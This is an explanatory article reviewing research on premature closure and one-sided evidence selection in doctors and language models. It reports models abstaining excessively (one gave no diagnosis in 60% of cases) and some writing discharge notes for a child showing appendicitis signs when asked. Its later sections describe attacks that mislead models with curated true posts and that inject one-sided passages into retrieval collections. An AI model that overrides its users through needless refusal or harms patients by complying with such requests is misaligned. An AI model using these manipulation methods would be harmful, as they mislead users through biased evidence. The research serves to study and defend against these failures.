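A distracting detail at the beginning more than halved accuracy and cut reading time by about 11%. Students also spent less time on the physical examination, which came after the detail, as they would if they had already made up their minds. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that closure comes between the misleading information and the error. They write, "The biasing information is the culprit, not premature closure." They reject the idea that closure is itself a bias, because they think it results from the confidence doctors place in an early, misleading idea.

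The results from Al Essa and colleagues support the claim that the distracting detail causes errors better than the claim about premature closure. When the detail came at the end, students did not read significantly faster than usual, but they made almost as many errors that matched it as when it came earlier. A distraction can therefore mislead people who have read the whole case at a normal pace. The researchers also acknowledge that faster reading might reflect confirmation bias, with students skimming the later screens for supporting evidence. They told students to work as quickly as possible and that first impressions are often correct, which may have encouraged closure in every version of the case.

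Other researchers treat premature closure as a separate bias, a tendency to stop early that doctors bring to any case. Prakash and colleagues list it as a distinct error from anchoring. In their simulations, they detected no difference in its frequency between the four emergencies or over the doctors' first year, as one would expect of a general habit. But all four scenarios could have contained something misleading, so the result doesn't exclude the other view.

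Premature closure may also stem from lack of knowledge. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* mentions poor diagnostic skill as a possible cause, alongside biases such as overconfidence. Al Essa and colleagues favour lack of knowledge as the explanation for why some people are easier to mislead than others. They cite their own earlier experiments, in which misleading details had no effect on doctors who knew which findings separate similar diseases. Their students scored only 0.27 even without a distraction, so many of them clearly lacked the knowledge. All the doctors in Prakash's simulations knew how the conditions present, yet most still closed too early. However, a doctor can know how a disease presents without knowing which findings would distinguish it from the most similar alternative.

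All three explanations can be true of one case, but they suggest different remedies. The woman's family doctor could write fuller notes, the hospital could require an examination of the legs before anyone accepts a referral diagnosis, or the doctors could learn which signs distinguish an embolism from heart failure.

### When the right option is missing

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (May 2026), Handler, Bedi and Shah tested language models for premature closure. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools. They removed the correct option from half of the questions in each set, then prompted the models to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate.

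The five models still chose an answer to 55 to 81% of the MedQA questions that had no correct option, and to 53 to 82% of those from AfriMed-QA. A second prompt told them they must abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct, and that withholding judgement is always safer than guessing. This cut the average rate of answering these questions on both tests from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most but also answered fewer of the intact questions correctly. The other four lost only one percentage point of accuracy on average.

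| Model | Answered MedQA questions with no correct option | Same, with the safety prompt | Gave unsafe guidance on adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 91% |

The multiple-choice test may not measure premature closure at all. The doctors in the woman's case needed more evidence, whereas the test gave a complete description of the patient but left the right diagnosis off the list. A model could work out the right diagnosis, notice that it wasn't listed, and choose the nearest alternative because exam questions normally include the right answer.

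The usual scoring of exams rewards this habit. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining earns nothing. Someone with probability p of being right gains on average by answering when p − (1 − p)c is above zero, which means when

p > c / (1 + c)

When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always improves a model's expected score. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct one earns one, answering helps only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. The safety prompt in effect set a high threshold, and the drop to 48% suggests that some of the original errors were guesses that the models would withhold under different rules. The remaining errors are harder to attribute to a habit of guessing, since the prompt explicitly forbade it. Asking for a diagnosis in the model's own words before showing the options could help separate these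 errors from guesses. If the model named the right disease and then chose a wrong option, the error would come from how it handled the list.

Handler and colleagues also tested open-ended replies to 861 health questions. On average, the models closed prematurely on 30% of them, or about 42% after excluding the 250 questions that gave enough information, where the scoring rules did not count a direct answer as closure. The rate was 73 to 96% on questions that lacked important details but contained no sign of danger, and 5 to 36% when the missing details came with signs of an emergency. The models seem to have responded much more to signs of danger than to missing information.

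The paper's definition of premature closure was broad. Its example for a question about recurrent hand tremors is a reply in which Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice. Listing many causes is nearly the opposite of settling on one, although the model did fail to ask for more information. On the 191 adversarial requests, which physicians had written to provoke unsafe replies, the error was often that the model did what the user asked. In one, a user described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child from hospital. Some models identified appendicitis as the likely diagnosis and wrote the notes anyway.

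Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest error rate on the altered exam questions and the lowest on the adversarial requests. Across the five models, the two rates have a correlation of about zero. They should rise together if both tests measured the same tendency to commit too soon, but a sample of five models is too small to be conclusive.

The exam results didn't need a judge, because a program can check whether a model chose an option. For the open-ended replies, Handler and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges, and both were among the models tested. The main results use GPT-5.4's verdicts. These gave GPT-5.4 itself the lowest rate of closure on the 861 health questions but favoured Claude on the adversarial requests. The two judges' agreement on closure was 0.685, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Physicians wrote detailed criteria for each question, which gave the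 judges a firmer basis for their verdicts, but the researchers list the use of model judges as a limitation.

An instruction to abstain works only if the model has some reason to be unsure. Telling the three hospital doctors to accept a diagnosis only if they were at least 85% sure would have changed nothing, because they were right to be 90% sure given the note. The same is true of a model whose context omits the contrary finding and shows no sign of the omission.

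### Stopping too soon and being unable to diagnose

A model that makes a wrong diagnosis from incomplete evidence may have stopped too soon, or it may have been unable to diagnose the patient even with more evidence. Feng, Lu and colleagues separated these possibilities in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (September 2026). They divided 1,050 published case reports into short pieces of evidence, about 26 per case, and showed them to a model one at a time, in an order it could not choose. After each piece, the model could wait for the next or end the case by choosing one of ten diagnoses.

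For each case, the researchers marked the earliest point at which the evidence was sufficient. If C(t) is the set of diagnoses still compatible with the first t pieces and y is the correct diagnosis, this point is

t* = min { t : C(t) = {y} }

A diagnosis made before t* is premature even if it is correct. Three other language models marked t* independently, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. Five graduate students with medical backgrounds then reviewed 200 cases and judged that t* was marked accurately in 94% of them.

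The nine models tested answered too early in 16 to 99% of cases. When an early answer was wrong, Feng and colleagues gave the same model the evidence up to t* in a new conversation, without its earlier diagnosis. Depending on the model, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49 to 78% of these cases, compared with 10% for guessing among ten options. In those cases the model had enough medical knowledge to identify the correct diagnosis but had answered before receiving the evidence it needed. In the remaining 22 to 51%, it ranked a wrong diagnosis first even with sufficient evidence, so waiting until t* would not have corrected the error.

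A model that ranks a diagnosis first in a separate test may not give that diagnosis to a patient. The researchers therefore reran every case that a model had answered too early, blocked any answer before t*, and then let the model decide.

| Model | Cases answered too early, out of 1,050 | Accuracy on those cases | Accuracy with early answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,041 | 10% | 56% |
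| Qwen3.8-27B | 384 | 47% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 371 | 33% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 258 | 37% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 178 | 46% | 77% |

Across the nine models, blocking early answers raised accuracy on these cases by 30 to 48 percentage points and turned a correct diagnosis into a failure in only 2 to 6% of them. This is stronger evidence that stopping early causes errors than the student experiment provides, because the researchers changed the stopping point and left the evidence as it was.

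The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary practice. Feng and colleagues removed cases that strong models could solve from superficial cues, so an early guess was more likely to be wrong than with typical patients. The block also relied on knowing t*, which nobody knows while treating a patient. On average, t* came at the 21st piece of evidence, so the models often had to wait through most of the case.

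Reasoning at length made premature closure worse. With reasoning switched on, seven models answered too early in 94 to 99.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 25% to 97%, and the accuracy of its diagnoses fell from 71% to 29%. By contrast, studies of numerical anchors usually find that reasoning helps. Closure may worsen because a model that writes out its reasoning builds a case for whichever diagnosis is ahead. After reasoning, the six Qwen models gave their top choice nearly all the probability, although their diagnoses were right only 11 to 38% of the time. They would almost always have given the same answer if asked again after the same reasoning.

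Some models have the opposite fault of not committing to a diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.8 answered too early in only 11% of cases but gave no diagnosis in 60%, even after seeing all the evidence. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test built on simulated consultations, describes both faults. In one case the model stopped at turn 11 with a plausible diagnosis, without reconciling it with a marked excess of one type of white blood cell. In another it used all 20 turns without reaching a diagnosis. Models can also hold back at first but still answer too early. In *TCM-DiagCommit* (2026), which tests traditional Chinese medicine, models committed to an answer in 1 to 14% of hard cases at the first stage of evidence. At the second stage, when the benchmark still counted the evidence as insufficient, they did so in 45 to 81%.

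Feng and colleagues then built a system that lets a model propose a diagnosis but not submit it on its own. A separate call to the model reviews the proposal and must cite exact passages from the patient's record. The system also supplies reference notes on the findings that distinguish similar diseases. Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 points across five models.

The reference notes mattered more than the review. In a test on 200 cases, Qwen3.8-27B answered too early 15% of the time with the whole system, 20% without the review and 47% without the notes. Three of the other four models followed the same pattern, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not. This fits the view that premature closure comes partly from lack of knowledge. The models could often recognise the right diagnosis once the evidence was complete, but that takes less knowledge than working out, halfway through, which other diagnosis is still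 possible and what would rule it out.

### When the model has to ask

In real consultations, doctors get further evidence only if they ask for it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) tested 32 models on twenty difficult blood cancer cases. In each of three rounds, a model had to request test results and other information one item at a time before giving its diagnosis and treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall.

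The models obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third. Several requested just one or two items in that round and never received the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more of the information scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. That doesn't prove that the extra information raised their scores, since a more capable model may be better at both gathering information and diagnosing.

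When models showed their reasoning, 91% of the written explanations reached the level that earlier researchers had proposed as high quality on a clinical reasoning rubric. Braitsch and colleagues describe premature closure, anchoring and ending the search early as the dominant failures, but they found any errors in only 9% of the explanations. The reasoning can be sound for the evidence it covers, and a reader may not notice the test that the model never requested.

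Making a model ask more questions does not necessarily help. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) had models interview simulated patients who each had one to four conditions at once. Forcing GPT-5.6 to continue past the point where it would have stopped, up to twenty questions, mostly added wrong diagnoses. By the end, it had identified an average of only 1.9 conditions in patients who had four.

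For one of the two groups of patients, GPT-5.6 named exactly the right conditions in 8% of interviews and in only 11% of cases when it received the complete record, so early stopping was clearly not the main problem. A simple statistical program recovered most of the sets of conditions from the same records, which shows that the records contained the information needed. In a further experiment, each patient had two equally serious conditions, and the interview opened with signs of one of them. GPT-5.6 found that condition about twice as often as the other, although its prompt included an instruction not to stop at one.

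In Feng's cases, the model received the next piece of evidence whatever diagnosis it favoured. In the interviews, GPT-5.6 chose the questions and kept asking about the condition it already suspected, which would explain why the results differ. The ward doctor could likewise have asked the woman ten more questions about salt, sleep and tablets without learning anything about her calf.

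## How search tools and a model's own queries select the evidence

A model that searches documents chooses what to look for, as GPT-5.6 did in the interviews with simulated patients. The search program then determines which documents the model sees. The evidence can become one-sided without anyone intending it, even when a user has asked the model to check a belief.

### One question from search to answer

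Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of invented documents so that they knew the right answer to every question. One question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three firsthand records from the time named Dagny Vantiel, the right answer, and three later records named Maren Corvane. The other documents were irrelevant. The model had eight steps. In each, it could either run a keyword search, which returned the titles and short snippets of up to three documents, or open one document in full. In some runs, the user added that they believed the answer was Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the model to check.

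Suppose the model searches for "Maren Corvane Tannerholt Meridian Tables". The later records match all five words, but the firsthand records lack two of them, so the query already puts Vantiel at a disadvantage. The search program then ranks the documents and returns only the top three to the model. The model chooses which of these to open based on their titles and snippets, and a nine-word snippet may not show whether a record dates from the time.

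Many research systems then summarise what they have read. A note that two sources name Corvane and one names Vantiel would be accurate, but it would leave out that the source naming Vantiel was a firsthand record. Finally, the answer can omit evidence that was kept through all the earlier stages, by naming Corvane without mentioning that any record gave a different name.

### Where each model lost the opposing evidence

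Xiao and Yu tracked all the stages except summarising, which their test did not include. They ran 200 questions of this kind with and without the user's wrong suggestion. For each run, they recorded whether the searches returned any document supporting the right answer and whether the model opened one.

| Model | Search returned opposing evidence (without → with suggestion) | Model opened it (without → with suggestion) | Accuracy lost (points) |
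|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 15.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Even without a suggestion, most models' searches returned no document supporting the right answer in about a quarter of runs.

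The two GPT models failed to find the evidence when they searched. When the user suggested an author, 79% of Luna's queries contained that name, compared with 14% without the suggestion. A correct suggestion raised Luna's accuracy by 30.5 points, the largest gain of any model, so its searches seem to have found whichever author the user named. The search program matched words, so Luna would have received the same one-sided results whether it preferred supporting evidence or just copied the name into its queries, and the experiment can't show which it did.

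Qwen3-Next's searches usually still returned the opposing evidence, but the model opened it less than half as often as before. The last three models in the table mostly opened the evidence but still answered wrongly. When GLM-5 had opened a document supporting the right answer, it still named the wrong candidate 25% of the time, compared with 1% when the user had made no suggestion. These models may have been deferring to the user. When models stated their own hypothesis before searching, the effects on accuracy were smaller and less consistent, although those hypotheses also differed in content.

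### Finding evidence and using it

Xiao and Yu then tested two corrective instructions on six of the models, keeping the wrong suggestion in place in every run. The first was to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering, and the second was to open at least one source for each candidate the model had seen. The table shows the change in percentage points from runs with no added instruction.

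| Model | Seek opposing evidence: opened it | Seek opposing evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened it | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

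Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next had trouble mainly with finding and opening the evidence, and their accuracy rose roughly as much as their rate of opening it. Seeking opposing evidence helped Luna and Sol more than reading both sides did, probably because reading both sides covered only candidates the model had already seen. For example, if Vantiel's name never appears in the search results, the model has no second side to read.

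GLM-5 was already opening the evidence before it received the instruction. With the instruction, its accuracy rose by 30.1 points, more than the 21.2 points it had lost after the suggestion. It opened opposing documents only slightly more often, so the instruction must have changed mainly how it used what it read.

MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing evidence and became less accurate. The experiment doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that the instruction to seek evidence against the leading hypothesis also applies when that hypothesis is right. A model that has settled on Vantiel would then look for the records that name Corvane. The number of opposing pages a model opens is therefore a poor measure of whether a correction worked. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and their documents were typically 17 or 18 words long. Real pages are longer, so a model has more opportunities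 to overlook or misread the evidence.

### How early results change later searches

The order of search results can change a model's answer even when the results are identical. In another test, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results to hold one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one supporting neither. The model had three steps in total. Placing the wrong document above the right one increased wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 points in nine of the ten models. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to be sure whether wrong answers rose or fell.

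When the researchers instead supplied all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine models. That comparison changed more than the need to search, but records of what Claude Opus 5 opened suggest that order affected its answers by influencing which documents it read. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 chose the wrong candidate in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't open the right document, and in none of the 58 runs where it did.

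Early results also affect what an agent looks for next. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a public research agent on 36 debatable claims, each with a fixed pool of documents. They compared pairs of runs, ranking the supporting documents first in one run and the opposing documents first in the other. Both runs started with the same query, but by the fourth round 63.9% of the pairs were using different queries and 75% had selected different sequences of documents.

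The researchers scored each document from −1 (opposing) to 1 (supporting) and compared the average of the first two documents read with the average of the whole pool. The two averages fell into different categories (positive, neutral or negative) in 49% of runs. An agent could cite every document accurately and still report the wrong balance of evidence.

If researchers know the agent's selection rule, they can correct for it, as with the six drug studies. The researchers logged the probability of each selection and gave more weight to documents the agent had been unlikely to choose. They combined this with predicted scores for the unread documents. The average error fell from 0.57 to 0.23, mostly because of the predictions, which had an error of 0.24 on their own. The method also requires a complete list of the documents in the pool, which nobody has for the open web.

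Documents that a search can never reach are a harder problem. Suppose a search can reach only half the pool, and that half has an average score of 0.4. The other half could average anything from −1 to 1, so the whole pool could average anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7. Searching the reachable half more thoroughly wouldn't narrow that range.

### Search-by-answer bias

The search program in the Tannerholt test only matched words. Many systems instead use a dense retriever, which converts the question and each passage into a list of numbers and ranks the passages by how similar their lists are to the question's. Developers build dense retrievers from language models, so a retriever may already contain an answer to the question. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested whether that answer affects which passages the retriever returns.

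One question asked for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy. The retrievers compared two passages, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Both address the question equally directly, so a retriever that looked only for passages about his citizenship would prefer each about half the time. Across 1,000 such pairs per retriever, the eight retrievers preferred the known answer in 62.5 to 94.6% of cases. The researchers measured how strongly each retriever's language model expected that answer:

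x = log p(known answer) − log p(alternative)

The larger x was, the more the retriever favoured the passage with the known answer, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.52.

A harder test compared passages that contain the expected answer but don't address the question with passages that address the question but give the alternative answer. For example, "Mukul Roy died in India" contains the expected country but doesn't give his citizenship. Retrievers still ranked the first kind of passage higher in 36.6 to 65% of cases. The rate was highest for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the largest retriever tested.

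These rates overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary searches, because Avigad and colleagues used only examples where the language model already favoured the known answer. The bias can also be helpful, since the known answer is often true. But when a question had several right answers, the retrievers still favoured the familiar ones. The researchers warn that the bias could also favour outdated facts, although they didn't test this. A retriever that had learned 23:40 from years of old timetables might rank those timetables above the railway's notice.

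### When different documents lead to the same verdict

One-sided searching does not always change the conclusion. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a fact-checking system that has a model write imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim, then searches for real documents that resemble them. For 500 claims from AVeriTeC, they prompted the model to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave a balanced view.

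The slant affected the search. Of the documents that either of two prompts retrieved, 44 to 58% were retrieved by only one. Yet the verdicts changed little. With supporting articles, the share of claims judged "supported" rose from 28.4 to 32.4%, and the share judged "refuted" fell by four points. With refuting or balanced articles, no category changed by more than 0.8 points.

The model did use the documents. Without any, it answered "not enough evidence" on 47% of the claims, compared with 2.4% when it had them. But it seems to have mattered little which of the available documents it got. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the documents may have been similar in meaning, or that the model may have relied on a few key pieces of evidence that every search found.

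The slant was also weaker than intended because the model refused to write at least one of the supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims, including one that 5G causes COVID-19. The study compared only total shares, so verdicts that changed in opposite directions could have cancelled out. On one claim the paper traces in detail, the original system and the three slanted versions gave three different verdicts between them.

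How robust a verdict is depends partly on how evenly the pool of documents is split. Suppose 80 of 100 documents refute a claim, 20 support it, and a slanted query makes each supporting document three times as likely to appear. The ratio of refuting to supporting documents in the results will be 80 to 60, so most will still refute the claim. If the pool is split 60 to 40, the ratio becomes 60 to 120, and most results will support the claim. Xiao and Yu's author questions had three documents on each side, so a slanted query could easily give one side a majority.

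Their user's suggestion also stayed in the conversation while the model wrote its answer. In the fact-checking system, the slanted articles guided only the search, and the final step used the claim and the retrieved evidence. A verdict should therefore be more robust when many documents repeat the same point and the judging step doesn't see the hypothesis behind the search. If the decisive fact appears in only one place, as with the railway's notice, the verdict is fragile.

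### How arguments and long reading move a model

A single document can also have a large effect on the opinions a model expresses. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) gave models arguments from 107 debates on Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. The arguments were written for people, not to manipulate a model, and the questions were worded neutrally. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether historic statues should come down. It always favoured removal after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against.

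When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, it took a negative view every time. When it also read one argument in favour, it took a negative view only 6.7% of the time. A search that missed that one argument would have reversed the model's usual answer.

For each of the five models tested on all 107 issues, even one-sided arguments made no difference on some issues. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 points more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading arguments against it. Without arguments, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time, but its refusals on such topics disappeared once it read arguments, even balanced ones. The study shows that ordinary documents can substantially change a model's opinions without anyone planting passages to mislead it, though a change of opinion isn't an error.

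Text can also shift a model's answers when nobody supplied it for that purpose. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models 51 political questions, gave them up to 80,000 words of political writing and asked again. Grok 4 changed its stated position 27.2% of the time and GPT-5 13.5%. Some answers might have changed anyway, but the stated positions generally moved towards the politics of the text. The text was only in the context and the model's parameters did not change, so a new conversation without it should start from the original position. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, incorrectly describes this reading as training.

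The models' stated positions changed less, by 1.7 to 10.8%, when they researched the topics on the web themselves. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. Summarising may therefore remove some of a text's influence along with its detail. The difference between reading and research was smaller for actions, such as choosing a tool that implied a political stance. Grok 4's choices shifted by 23.3% after reading and 24.7% after research.

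Sentences less relevant to a question could still change the model's answer. In a smaller test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers. It still changed 90% when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences closest in topic to each question. Someone who checked only the passages about the question could therefore miss what changed the answer.

### Conflicts that the answer does not mention

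A user could notice a one-sided selection if the model reported disagreements between its sources. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, pairs of documents that contradicted each other. In one pair, one document said the first Pokémon game came out in 1996 and the other said 1989. The prompt asked the model to point out any conflict, but the model answered only that the game came out in 1989. Across 1,500 questions with this kind of prompt, it mentioned the conflict 35.3% of the time.

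The researchers then averaged the model's internal activity when it answered from one document, did the same for the other, and took the difference as a direction. An answer's position along that direction showed almost perfectly which document the model was using. Pushing the activity one way along it raised the second document's share of answers from 51.5% to 74.7%, and pushing it the other way lowered that share to 32.2%.

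Whether the model mentioned the conflict depended on a different pattern, which was strongest in a later layer, just before the model began its answer. Adjusting this pattern and a related one made the model mention the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where the prompt had failed to do so. Choosing a source and reporting a disagreement therefore seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this model. Larger models may work differently, although the much larger ones in Xu's study also often picked a side when the evidence conflicted.

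These unstated choices matter most when one model summarises documents for another. The second model would receive 1989 as an ordinary fact and could repeat it on every run.

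## Misleading a model with selected true statements

A search tool can favour one side without anyone intending it. People also select evidence on purpose, and they can mislead a reader using only true statements. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) call this "paltering" in *Artful Paltering*.

One of their examples is a recruiter who has interviewed ten people for a job and found only one, Claire, who could do it. While negotiating her pay, the recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews. Both statements are true, but Claire will probably conclude that the recruiter could easily hire someone else. Claiming to have three other suitable candidates would be a lie by commission. If Claire remarked that there must be many other good candidates, staying silent would be a lie by omission.

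In the negotiation experiments by Rogers and colleagues, people who paltered (misled others with true statements) did about as well as people who lied outright, and found their behaviour easier to justify. The people they misled saw little difference between paltering and lying once they learned the truth.

The drug manufacturer that sends only its six positive studies is paltering if it wants the reader to take them as typical. The traveller who pasted an old timetable wasn't trying to mislead anyone, so she wasn't paltering.

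Someone who checks the recruiter's statements one at a time will find nothing wrong, because Claire infers the false claim herself. Both statements would also have been true if five of the ten candidates had been excellent. Even a more accurate checker would mark them "true" in either case, so Claire can't learn from the result which case she is in.

### Rumours assembled from true posts

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether this works on language models. They used 1,090 rumours and 4,950 factual posts from Twitter about six news events in 2014 and 2015, including the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, a siege in a Sydney café and the Germanwings plane crash. For each rumour, a group of language models chose true details and arranged them in a short feed that made the rumour seem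 plausible without stating it as fact. One of these models checked every post against the source records.

One rumour was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The feed had seven posts. The early ones described the start of the attack and placed Merabet at the scene, and the later ones mentioned a hashtag in his name and confirmed his death. The model that read them accepted the rumour in all five runs. None of the posts established who died first, and the model seems to have inferred the order of the deaths from the order of the posts. In fact, the gunmen shot Merabet in the street as they were leaving, after killing people inside the magazine's offices.

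Let E be the evidence behind the posts and h the rumour. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when

every post is true, E ⊭ h, and the reader accepts h

where ⊭ means "does not establish". Checking the posts one at a time tests only whether each post is true. It doesn't test whether E establishes h.

The researchers gave the feeds to 14 models. Each model first read the feed without the rumour, gave an interpretation and rated its confidence. The researchers then showed it the rumour and asked whether the feed supported it. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, had the highest rate at 91.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, from late 2025, had the lowest at 42.4%.

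The feeds caused most of this acceptance. In a separate test with 158 of the rumours, the researchers told three small models to judge from the evidence but gave them no posts. The models called at most 5.5% of the rumours true. With the feeds, they called between 57% and 89% true.

The way the material was put together mattered, as did the choice of facts. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure reached 77% acceptance, while one model working from a single prompt and the same pool of posts reached 27%. Telling the reading model to reason step by step raised acceptance by 3.1 and 6.8 points in the two small models tested this way.

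The dataset labels a claim a "rumour" if the original annotators marked it as either false or unverified, so some rumours may be true. One of the paper's examples is the claim that the gunman in a 2014 shooting in Ottawa was a convert to Islam. The material for that feed mentioned reports of a conversion, so a model that answered "supported" was not clearly wrong. The study therefore measures how often models accept claims that the evidence doesn't establish, not how often they accept false claims.

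Most of the 14 models were small or old by late 2026, and none was a current frontier model. Acceptance of the rumours fell with each new version of Claude Haiku, and GPT-4.1 accepted fewer than its two smaller versions. But the largest Qwen2.5 model accepted more than the smallest, 72% against 55%. Better models may be harder to mislead in this way, but the evidence is thin.

### What five readers and a judge added

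Hu and colleagues then tested two common ways of catching one model's mistakes. In the first, they ran a model five times on each rumour and took the majority answer. The majority still accepted 59.6 to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. All five runs received the same feed, so voting could not remove the errors that the feed caused.

The second method added a judge, another model that saw the original feed and all five reports, including their reasoning and stated confidence. It accepted 57.7 to 69.5%. No post gave the order of deaths in the Charlie Hebdo attack, but the judge agreed with the readers that Merabet died first.

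In the Sydney case, the feed combined reports of hostages with a count of 13 people, and the rumour was that there were 13 hostages. Only three of the five readers accepted the rumour. The split suggested that the evidence was weak, but a majority vote reduced it to a "yes", and the judge agreed. The judge correctly rejected the Ottawa rumour, which four of the five readers had accepted.

The judge was a small version of DeepSeek-R1 that had accepted 76.8% of the rumours when it was one of the readers. A stronger judge might have done better, so these figures are better evidence about adding a similar reviewer than about review in general.

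### Why an influential post is not necessarily good evidence

One might hope to detect misleading feeds by finding the posts that influence the model most. Hu and colleagues measured this influence through the log-odds that a model gives to a claim:

m = log [P(true) / P(false)]

The pull of a post is m when the model sees only that post, minus m when it sees no posts. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.2 when it sees no posts and 0.6 when it sees one post, that post has a pull of about 1.8.

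The measure does find posts that affect the verdict. The researchers took 223 misleading feeds and deleted the most influential post from each. Averaged over six small models, this reversed a "true" verdict in 15.5% of the feeds, compared with 4.8% when they deleted another post at random. But inserting the same influential posts into ordinary feeds about the same events didn't consistently raise belief in the rumour, so their effect depended mainly on the story built around them.

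To test whether strong pulls indicate deception, the researchers invented small worlds in which a program stored every fact, such as the order of events, so that they could check exactly how well each story was supported. Suppose one post establishes that the power failed before the alarm rang, and another that the alarm rang before the doors locked. Together they prove that the power failed before the doors locked. If the second post instead mentions only that the doors locked before the guard left, the story may suggest the same conclusion, but nothing in it connects the power failure to the doors.

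Three models correctly accepted the well-supported claims 96 to 100% of the time. The researchers then used the standard deviation to measure how much the pull varied among the posts in each story. For example, three posts with pulls of 0.2, 0.3 and 3.1 have a standard deviation of about 1.6, whether the third post is an official announcement or a clever hint.

The threshold was set so that only 10% of short, plain fragments exceeded it. Depending on the model, 73 to 100% of the misleading stories and 81 to 100% of the well-supported ones exceeded it. An alarm based on this measure would therefore go off for well-supported stories as often as for misleading ones. In one model, Qwen3-8B, the pulls were usually more uneven when the story was well supported.

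A passage can change a reader's mind by proving a conclusion or by only insinuating it. A tool that highlights the most influential passage can help a person decide where to look, but the person still has to work out whether the passage proves the conclusion.

### One-sided passages on contested questions

The rumours concerned matters of fact, such as who died first. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, studied 452 questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether to impose stricter carbon regulations. For each question, a search program retrieved the five most relevant passages from a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages, and a language model read them and wrote an answer. The researchers then added one, five or ten passages that all argued for the same side. They could not change the existing pages, the search program or the model.

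Adding passages to a collection also removes others from the model's context, which holds only five. If ten new passages are all more relevant to the question than the existing ones, they can take all five places. In the tests, a system with no defence lost between 15 and 98% of the relevant ordinary passages it would otherwise have retrieved, even though they were still in the collection.

Since these questions have no agreed correct answer, Wu and Saxena could not count errors. They measured the change in stance instead. The researchers converted several passages with different views on a question into lists of numbers, as a dense retriever does. They found the direction u in which those lists varied most and used it to score any passage d:

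score(d) = u · E(d)

where E(d) is the passage's list of numbers. On 350 passages, the rankings from this score had a correlation of 0.91 with GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed a position. The bias in an answer is its score after the added passages minus its score before.

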